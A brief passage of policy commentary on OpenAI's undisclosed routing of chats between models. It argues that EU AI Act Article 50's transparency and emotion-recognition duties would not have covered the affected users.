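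Turley was willing to explain the routing once people complained, so OpenAI might well have passed a test of whether it would be comfortable disclosing the practice, but by then users had spent days guessing. Article 50 would probably not have helped them even if it had already applied, because they knew they were talking to an AI both before and after the switch. Its emotion-recognition duty covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not the typed messages these users sent.
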